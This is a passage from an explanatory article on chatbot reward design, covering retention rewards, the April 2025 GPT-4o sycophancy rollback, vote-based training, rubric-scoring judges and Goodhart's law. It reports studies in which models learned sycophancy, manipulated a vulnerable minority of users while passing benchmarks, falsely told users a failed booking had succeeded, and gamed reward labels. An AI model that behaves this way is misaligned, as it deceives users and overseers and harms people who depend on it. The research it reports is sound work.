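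Rewarding retention might discourage the cruder tactics. In a further test, other people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for a chatbot that "grabbed" the user by the arm, but 43 for the curiosity hook, which had kept people longest. These ratings measure intentions about an imaginary app rather than actual departures, but they suggest that a company could reward retention and still train its chatbot to use the most effective tactic.

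Longer-term effects are harder to establish. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of optimising a chatbot for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. The best experimental evidence on warmth comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activations to vary its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

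In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew. They became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

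So people can want something more while liking it less, and retention measures only how much they want it. The experiment did not measure retention, because the researchers set the schedule. Kirk and colleagues also concluded that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will later approve of such behaviour. This is a problem for nearly all the human ratings of chatbots since 2016, which came from people who had a single short conversation or read one.

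There is also evidence that companion chatbots help some users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) says it is uncertain whether emotional engagement with chatbots helps or harms, and notes that some users credit companions with reducing their loneliness or even their suicidal thoughts. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily eased loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. It also describes earlier work in which people who turned to companions out of loneliness could become more isolated from others with longer use.

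*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at the end. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the end. Those who were more engaged at the end also spent less time with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect association between early use and later wellbeing was tiny, at −0.03 or closer to zero on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

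That study does not show which came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time spent with people and final wellbeing in the same survey. Unhappy people may see their friends less and talk to a chatbot more as a result. Rewarding retention poses a similar problem either way, because the reward rises when a lonely user comes back every day, whether the chatbot is easing the loneliness or prolonging it.

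## Thumbs-up as a reward term: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People use general assistants such as ChatGPT for advice as well as company, and good advice sometimes disappoints them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. For this update, it had added users' votes to the reward. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected them, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

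The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation the company published on April 29.

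### How a vote becomes a reward

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. Votes were too scarce to be very useful in the 2019 experiment at MIT, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and collects plenty of them.

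Although the votes come from users, the reward is still partly hand-crafted, because OpenAI decided to count votes and how much weight to give them relative to qualities such as correctness. A thumbs-up on a compliment rates only that reply, so it doesn't show that the user wants a chatbot that compliments everybody.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weight. The traveller from Lisbon now wants to quit their job, move there and open a café with two months' savings. A candid reply asks how they will pay the rent in the third month. A flattering one praises their courage and tells them to go for it. Each reply has a score for quality, $q$, and one for predicted approval, $a$, and the reward is

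$$r = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

where $w$ is the weight on approval.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, $q$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Approval, $a$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward at $w = 0.2$ | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reward at $w = 0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Reward at $w = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The candid reply leads by $0.3 - 0.7w$, so the ranking reverses once $w$ passes about 0.43, even though the replies and the users' opinions of them have not changed.

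Several small changes can together reverse the ranking even if none of them does so alone. Suppose three training changes each raise the effective weight on approval by 0.1, from a starting value of 0.2. The candid reply still ranks higher when each change is tested separately, at a weight of 0.3, but it ranks lower when all three are combined, at a weight of 0.5. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that the changes in the April update, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic.

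Flattery would also become more common before the ranking reversed. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The best policy then gives the candid reply 83% of the time at $w = 0.2$, 71% at 0.3 and 38% at 0.5.

OpenAI has not published the weights on its reward terms, but Meta has for a similar experiment. Han and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to say "bye" too often, kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights on a model's prediction of heart emojis.

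| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score fell by a similar amount at both non-zero weights. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues also found that their model for predicting users' heart reactions was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. A reward of this kind does little to discourage pleasing falsehoods, so the other reward terms have to do so. The researchers preferred the weight of 0.1 after comparing the results. This is a sensible way to choose if the comparison includes whatever was lost in gaining the extra approval.

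### The tests before release

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such tests, the company looks at votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because votes were now also part of the reward, good votes were weak evidence that the model gave better advice.

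Expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision is understandable, since the testers had only a vague unease to weigh against quantitative data.

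### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic and that the update included a new reward based on votes, but not that the votes caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift.

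Isolating the effect of the thumbs-up votes would require an ablation, which means training the same model without them and comparing the two versions. OpenAI has not published one, so the claim that the votes made ChatGPT sycophantic is a plausible guess by people who could see the training data.

Later research gives some support to this guess and some reasons for caution. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

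But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. In Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. Votes in ChatGPT probably resemble those in Chatbot Arena more closely. So voters may not favour agreement much in general, but may favour it strongly when they have behaved badly and want to be told they haven't.

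Much of a model's sycophancy also comes from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to test three openly documented model families after each training stage. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one family, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more in the next stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, although that stage rewarded answers that a program could verify.

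These results make it unlikely that approval signals are the only source of sycophancy. But the thumbs-up reward could still have contributed to it in the April update. Yang and colleagues did not study a reward based on live votes, and something in the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic than the previous version.

### Training on simulated votes

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on training with user votes when some users reward bad advice. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on simulated conversations, in which other language models played the users and supplied the approval or disapproval. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, the form that thumbs-up data takes. After each round, they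 collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

The first experiments assumed that every user would reward harmful replies under the right circumstances. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

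Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held without any mention of gullibility.

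The small share offers little protection because a policy can reply differently to different people. If $s_g$ stands for conversations with the users who reward harm and $s_n$ for all others, the expected reward is

$$J = 0.02\,J_g\big(\pi(\cdot|s_g)\big) + 0.98\,J_n\big(\pi(\cdot|s_n)\big)$$

As long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can maximise the reward from each one separately, so the best replies to the 2% are the same as they would be if all users were in that group. When the group is smaller, those replies are harder to discover in training, but each one earns the same reward.

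It does make the harm harder to detect. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A user test that reports only averages could miss the problem in the same way.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked as well as they had hoped. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling.

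The votes in this experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. They argue that the same trouble would arise if only a small minority of real users voted as the simulated ones did, and it seems plausible that a minority would vote that way for flattery and political agreement. The experiment is a warning about vote-based rewards in general, but it doesn't explain the GPT-4o episode, in which the flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days.

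### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also added another designer-chosen term to the reward, a score that measured sycophancy in replies directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new default model, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

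A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, had no section on sycophancy. It did cover emotional reliance. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, 96.1% of replies from the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the company's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor.

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026, for advice on 30 decisions, each time telling the model which way the user was leaning. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the study found no significant trend since 2024. These results are consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, since a model can stop praising users excessively and still mostly list reasons for what the user already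 favors.

Models differ widely on stricter measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted how often 14 models endorsed claims that called for correction or qualification, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

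Whether votes still push a model towards sycophancy depends on how agreeable it already is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy or get help with emails. When simulated users pressed the model to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

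Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that 1,500 participants liked extra sycophancy slightly less than the usual amount. But the results may depend on the topic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied personal conflicts, people clearly preferred a model that validated them unconditionally.

Ordinary sycophancy may also harm decisions less than many researchers feared. Conlon and Schwardmann found that when people with opposite initial leanings talked to the ordinary model, their choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without it. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. People apparently learned something from the ordinary model even though it leaned their way. With the more sycophantic version, the effect shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations.

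## Written criteria scored by a language model

Votes and heart emojis show that a user liked a reply, but not why. Some researchers have therefore gone back to writing down their criteria, as Li and colleagues did in 2016, but in sentences instead of formulas. A language model reads the list of criteria, called a rubric, along with the conversation, and decides whether a reply meets them.

A language model can usually judge whether a question in a reply follows from what the partner just said, while a formula can only do something simpler, such as count the question marks. The designer still writes the criteria, and a quality missing from them adds nothing to the reward.

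### Six dimensions with changing weights

*SocialRL* trains small language models to play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Ethan is playing a board game with Benjamin and has to get him to take his turns faster without offending him. These conversations have a purpose, unlike small talk, but they are much closer to everyday conversation than a ticket booking is.

After each of the character's replies, a judge (a separate language model with 35 billion parameters) scores it on six dimensions.

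| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Progress towards the character's own goal |
| Strategic positioning | A sensible tactic, such as making a concrete offer or holding firm |
| Relational attunement | Tact, warmth and attention to the partner's feelings |
| Persona consistency | A fit with the character's profile and way of speaking |
| Contextual coherence | A relevant response to the last turn, without repetition or contradiction |
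| Turn quality | A concise, natural reply that neither stalls nor ends the conversation too soon |

For each dimension, the judge writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for that particular moment. In the board game, one might be that Ethan proposes a specific way to shorten Benjamin's turns. The score for dimension $i$ at turn $t$ is the share of its $M_i$ criteria that the reply passes, and the process reward is a weighted sum of the six scores:

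$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{pass}_{i,j}, \qquad R_{\text{process},t} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\,r_{t,i}$$

The weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and change during the conversation. Coherence, persona and rapport count for more at the start, and goals and tactics count for more in the middle. At the end, the weights balance finishing the business with keeping the relationship. The judge infers the stage from the context and sets the weights itself, giving no dimension more than 0.5.

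At every turn except the last, the full reward is $0.3\,R_{\text{process},t}$. On the last turn $T$, the program adds a score for the outcome:

$$\tilde R_T = 0.3\,R_{\text{process},T} + R_{\text{outcome}}$$

This formula has the side effect of rewarding extra turns, because the process reward is never negative. For example, if each reply passes 80% of its weighted criteria, it earns 0.24. If the character achieves the goal now, the conversation ends and the last turn earns 1.24. If the character waits one turn, the total is $0.24 + 0.95 \times 1.24$, or about 1.42, where 0.95 is the discount on later rewards. Waiting gives a higher total whenever replies pass more than about 18% of their weighted criteria and the goal stays within reach. The turn-quality criteria count against needless stalling, and the number of turns is limited, so the effect may be small in practice, but it is a mild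 version of the incentive in Chai's reward for continuing the conversation.

The judge also writes the criteria and sets the weights after reading the reply, so the model can't earn points by reciting criteria it has never seen. But the judge can use different criteria and weights for two replies to the same message. Suppose a reply passes every criterion on two dimensions and fails every criterion on the other four. It scores 0.33 with equal weights, but would score 1 if the judge gave each of the two good dimensions a weight of 0.5. The judge's instructions are to start with default weights and stay close to them when unsure, which makes such an extreme case unlikely.

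The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), resembles REINFORCE but uses a second network's prediction of the return from each point in the conversation as the baseline. A tactful reply during a quarrel can then count as better than expected even if the conversation ends badly. A common alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward of a group of sampled conversations as the baseline, although the fifth turn may be an agreement in one conversation and a refusal in another. With the same rewards and GPT-5.5 as the partner, a model trained with PPO achieved 63.3% of its goals, compared with 53.4% for one trained with GRPO.

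### What the criteria improved

The researchers tested the method on four small models and compared it with other training methods on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. These results are averages over conversations with four partner models. Relationship change is a judge's estimate, from −1 to 1, of how much more or less the partner likes the character by the end.

| Training | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
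|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 0.311 |
| Imitation of conversations by GPT-4o | 47.4% | 0.292 |
| Preferences between stretches of conversation | 43.9% | 0.310 |
| Rewards for single utterances (*Sotopia-RL*) | 48.6% | 0.260 |
| Reward for the outcome (ArCHer) | 41.6% | 0.294 |
| *SocialRL* | 52.3% | 0.358 |

GPT-5.5, without this training, scored 69.0% and 0.388. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four sets of scenarios and all four trained models. But in the 14 hardest scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two of the four models' goal scores fell after training, from 6.58 to 5.94 and from 7.05 to 6.22 out of 10.

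Most of the improvement came from the written criteria. Qwen2.5-7B achieved 52.5% of its goals with GPT-5.5 before training, 53.2% after training with only the outcome reward, and 63.3% with the full method. This is good evidence that scoring each reply helps with credit assignment. The researchers also retrained the model leaving out one dimension at a time.

| Dimension removed | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
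|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |

Contextual coherence includes relevance. Removing this dimension lowered goal achievement by only 0.7 percentage points, which is close to the variation between repeated tests of the same model, though the relationship score fell more noticeably. This doesn't show that relevance is unimportant, because the test measured goals and relationships, and replies could have become less relevant without much effect on either score. Current language models also usually respond to the last message without extra training, so a relevance criterion has less to correct than it would have had in 2016.

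None of the six dimensions measures whether a reply is interesting. A reply can be tactful, brief, in character and on topic and still be dull. The judge could write a criterion about interest under turn quality, but it isn't told to. A good story about the custard tart would gain no points unless it helped with the goal or the relationship, and it might lose points as padding.

The board game example shows how much the score depends on the designer's definition of success. Before training, Ethan told Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin then proposed a one-minute limit, and Ethan agreed. The judge gave Ethan 0 for the goal because the solution wasn't his. After training, Ethan suggested a timer, Benjamin proposed ninety seconds, and Ethan got 1 for the goal. The relationship score was +0.6 both times. The group got a faster game either way, so the difference matters for training a negotiator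 but perhaps not for building a chatbot for someone who just wants pleasant company.

The changing weights also seem to have helped. They achieved 63.3% of goals, compared with 60.9% for the best fixed weights found in a coarse search and 58.7% for equal weights.

Three people checked the judges' scores on 100 conversations. Their average ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.816 for single replies, 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. The judges therefore seem fairly reliable on conversations of this kind. But all the conversation partners in the experiments were language models, and the three people rated goals, relationships and criteria, not whether they would have enjoyed the conversation.

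### Progress, repetition and compliments

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* uses a more direct measure of progress. A judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates from 0 to 10 how far a character has achieved its goal, both before and after each reply. If the rating was $s$ and the reply changed it by $g$, the reward is

$$r^{\text{goal}} = \frac{\hat g + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g \geq 0 \\ g/s & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

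A reply that raises the rating from 4 to 7, half the distance to 10, earns 0.75. One that leaves it unchanged earns 0.5, and one that lowers it from 4 to 3 earns 0.375.

The program multiplies this reward by a factor for avoiding repetition:

$$r^{\text{rep}} = 1 - \text{R2}(a_i, a_{i-2})$$

Here R2 measures the overlap in two-word sequences between the character's reply $a_i$ and its own previous one, $a_{i-2}$. An exact repeat gets a factor of 0, which cancels the whole reward. A reply with no overlap gets the maximum factor of 1, so making it even more different earns nothing extra. This fixes a serious fault in the 2016 reward, where a sufficiently unusual reply could make up for any loss of coherence. But R2 would still miss the loop in which both speakers were called Daniel.

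Without the repetition factor, two characters planning a team event traded the same pair of sentences from turn 14 to turn 19. The average goal score fell only slightly, from 7.63 to 7.59 out of 10. Such loops may have been rare, or most may have begun after the characters had got what they wanted.

Removing the goal term hurt performance more, lowering the goal score to 7.21. The relationship score barely changed, from 3.40 to 3.39 on a scale from −5 to 5.

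The earlier example of two characters trading compliments comes from this test. The full transcripts of Finnegan, a painter, and Isabella, who treats animals, are messier than the researchers' summary. Finnegan does answer Isabella's question about her praise, one turn later. The comparison conversation, from the model trained with the goal term, is also full of compliments and ends with such a question unanswered. The example is therefore weak evidence that a goal reward prevents mutual flattery. The drop in the average goal score is better evidence that the reward keeps characters on task.

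A goal reward is also of little use when the speakers have no goal. If two people are chatting to pass the time, the judge cannot measure how close they are to a goal, and a turn spent on compliments may be as good as any other.

### Paying for information instead of question marks

In the 2019 experiments, a reward for question words and question marks produced a chatbot that kept asking the same question. Two rewards from 2026 are based on what a question is about or the information it elicits.

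Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, took exam-style questions with known answers and had a language model remove important details. One example asks for a diagnosis of a patient with chest pain but leaves out the patient's age, medical history and test results. The same language model lists the $m$ missing points. At each turn before the last, a judge counts how many of these points the reply asks about, $c_t$, and gives the reward

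$$r_t = \begin{cases} -2.0 & \text{for answering early} \\ -0.8 & \text{for a question with } c_t = 0 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0 < c_t < m \\ 1.0 & \text{if } c_t = m \end{cases}$$

On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and asking another question scores −2. Asking a patient with chest pain whether they play football would incur a penalty of 0.8, but it would have earned the full reward under the older rule.

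The higher reward for covering everything at once may not encourage efficiency. Suppose two points are missing and the model gives the correct answer on the last turn. Asking about both together gives a total reward of $1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0$, while asking about one at a time gives $0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6$. The slower method therefore scores higher if training adds up the rewards, even if later rewards are discounted, as long as the discount factor is above about 0.56. If training averages over turns instead, the faster method scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.87. Zhao and colleagues define the reward for each turn but give no formula for combining the turns, so it is unclear which method their reward design encourages.

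The formula also rewards repeated questions, because the judge counts the points that the latest question covers even if the user has already supplied them. Asking for the patient's age twice could earn 0.8 twice. The repeated question now has to be relevant, which is an improvement.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, pay only for new information. They began with real requests to a commercial assistant and removed parts of them. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a hidden fact only when a question asks for it. If a question obtains a set Δ of facts that the model did not have before, its reward is

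$$R_{\text{turn}} = \alpha \min(|\Delta|, \delta_{\max}) + Q$$

The first term rewards each new fact up to a cap, $\delta_{\max}$, so that one very productive question doesn't dwarf the differences between the others. $Q$ is the average value of $F_1 - \lambda L$ over possible continuations of the conversation. $F_1$ measures how well the eventual answer covers the facts in the full request without adding unsupported ones, $L$ is the number of further turns, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per turn. A question that obtains nothing new gets the average $Q$ of the alternatives minus $\lambda$.

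Suppose the traveller asks for a restaurant in Lisbon without mentioning their budget or that they don't eat fish. The table compares three possible questions under each reward. The settings for the last column are invented: α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, the cap is two facts, and $F_1$ is 0.9 once the chatbot has both.

| Question | Contains a question mark | Missing points covered | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
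| "What's your budget, and is there anything you don't eat?" | 1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| "What's your budget?" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| "Do you play football?" | 1 | −0.8 | 0.825 |

The question-mark rule gives all three the same score. The new-information reward scores the double question highest. Even with a cap of one fact, the double question would still score λ higher than asking one question at a time, which takes another turn. Zhang and colleagues compare alternative questions at the same point in a conversation, so later rewards for new facts don't count in favor of the slower route.

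All the questions and simulated answers were prepared in advance. The model then learned to imitate each question with a weight proportional to $e^{\hat A/\beta}$, where $\hat A$ is the question's reward standardised against the alternatives. This weight has the same exponential form as the best policy under a KL penalty.

After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, and only 5.2% of requests that were already complete. A written instruction encouraging questions was much less precise, producing them for 47.2% of the vaguest requests and 42.8% of the complete ones. Imitating the highest-reward sequences had already raised the rate on the vaguest requests to 85.6%, so much of the gain did not require comparing good and bad questions.

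The parts of the reward had different effects. Without the immediate reward for new facts, the model recovered 0.68 facts per question instead of 0.76 on requests whose purpose was unclear. Without the estimate of future value, the $F_1$ score of its final answers on those requests fell from 0.64 to 0.58, because the model had learned to ask for facts that were easy to get rather than facts that would improve the answer.

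Both rewards depend on knowing what is missing, which the researchers know because they removed it themselves. Nobody has removed anything from a remark like "I just got back from Lisbon", and it has no correct reply to check the facts against. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 39.3% of their original messages as greetings, test messages or remarks that depended on an earlier context, and they eventually kept only 5%. Much casual conversation would fall into the discarded group.

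A designer could invent a list of facts about the traveller, like the personal details in PersonaChat, and reward the chatbot for discovering them. This would probably train the chatbot to interview the traveller, since it would get no reward for telling a good story. It would also get the same reward for learning the name of the traveller's hotel as for learning that their mother is ill. People also make up their minds as they talk, and a fixed list would miss this. Zhang and colleagues, who use a fixed list of hidden facts, give the example of shopping, where preferences may appear or change during the conversation.

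### Exploiting a judge that can read

A language-model judge detects crude tricks, but training can still find weaknesses in the criteria or the judge.

One problem is excessive questioning. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to ask for missing details and another to correct false claims in a user's request. After training, the second model corrected every false claim before answering in 89.4% of cases, up from 18.8%, but it also asked needless questions in 46.3% of conversations, up from 0.8%. On the same task, the first model asked needless questions in 21.0% of conversations and answered correctly 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the second model.

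The reward had no charge for length. Read literally, it also took away 2 points for any answer before the last permitted turn, even if the model already had everything it needed. Either feature could have encouraged the extra questions, though the researchers did not test this. The habit carried over to requests that were clear from the start. The original model had answered all of these directly, while the two trained models did so only 62.5% and 50% of the time. (All the published rates are multiples of one eighth, so this test may have included only eight clear requests.)

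On ordinary medical exam questions with nothing missing, the model trained to correct false claims improved from 65.3% to 99.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.3%. This result is also suspicious, because the model has only 7 billion parameters and practice in correcting users shouldn't teach it that much medicine. The training data included other medical exam questions, which may have overlapped with the test. The same judge graded the model's training and its tests, so the model may also have learned a form of answer that the judge tends to accept. A different judge confirmed an improvement for the model trained on missing details, but only on conversations with missing information.

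The clearest failure came from letting a model influence which criteria applied to it. In one version of the method in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, the model labelled each of its turns as goal-oriented or social. Goal-oriented turns earned the reward for progress, and social turns earned one for following the model's own plan. After about 50 training steps, the model labelled every turn as social. Its goal score fell from 8.27 before reinforcement learning to 8.10 after it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the difference in scale between the rewards, since one ran up to 1 and the other up to 5.

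Results improved when the program, instead of the model, chose which reward to use. The program generates several replies to the same message and measures the variance of their goal ratings. If the variance is above a threshold, it uses the progress reward. Otherwise, it uses the reward for following the plan. This version reached 8.78.

The threshold is needed because judges' ratings are noisy. The researchers took 50 conversations and made trivial changes to each, such as adding a space or replacing one word. The variance of the judge's goal ratings across these near-identical versions ranged from 0 to 0.6. Training on small differences would therefore often reward random variation. The best threshold they found was 0.3, which filters out some of this noise but not all.

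A plan can also easily meet a requirement about form without having much substance. The same method gives a plan up to 2 points for containing both an instruction and an objective. In all five published examples from the trained model, the plan ends with a phrase that begins "Objective:". Some of these objectives are useful, but others are vague, such as to "maintain a productive and respectful collaboration". A separate score for the plan's predicted success limits this problem. The requirement still helped, since removing the completeness points lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.41.

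Flattery is a harder problem when the judge also values good relationships. *SocialRL* instructs its judge not to confuse the partner's approval with progress, and adds that pleasing the partner can hurt the goal in a negotiation. That distinction works because the character wants something besides approval. In small talk, a speaker may mostly want to be liked, so the judge would need another criterion to tell warmth from flattery.

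Testing with a second judge gives some protection against a model that has learned what one judge scores highly, though it works better for some judgments than for others. When Zhao and colleagues had three judges score the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60% to 80% of the time on the scores for the questions that came before it.

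## Why an incomplete reward fails under optimisation

Formulas, users' votes and language models' evaluations are all stand-ins for what people value, and training on any of them can raise the score without improving the conversation. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them "for control purposes". The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

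Goodhart's law doesn't specify when the collapse comes or how bad it is. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional form, selecting high scores also selects errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal form, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, as a teacher would by editing the class's grades. In the adversarial form, somebody with different aims games the measure. Several of these often happen together.

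### The best of sixteen noisy scores

Suppose each reply has a true quality $V$, and a program gives it the score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The chatbot writes 16 replies and sends the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, which makes the best score about 2.5. To find how much of this is quality, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero, it is

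$$E[V\,|\,U=u] = u\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)}$$

The variances are equal here, so half of the score comes from quality and half from luck. The chosen reply has an average quality of only 1.25, whereas a judge who could see quality directly would have averaged 1.77.

With 1,000 replies instead of 16, the best score rises to about 4.6 and its quality to 2.3. Quality stays at half the score, but it still improves with more selection. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since the designer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to discount the score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a chatbot that gets worse with training, so in that case at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

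### Errors with heavy tails

Huge errors in the reward may be more common than they would be under a normal distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can remove the benefit of optimisation entirely.

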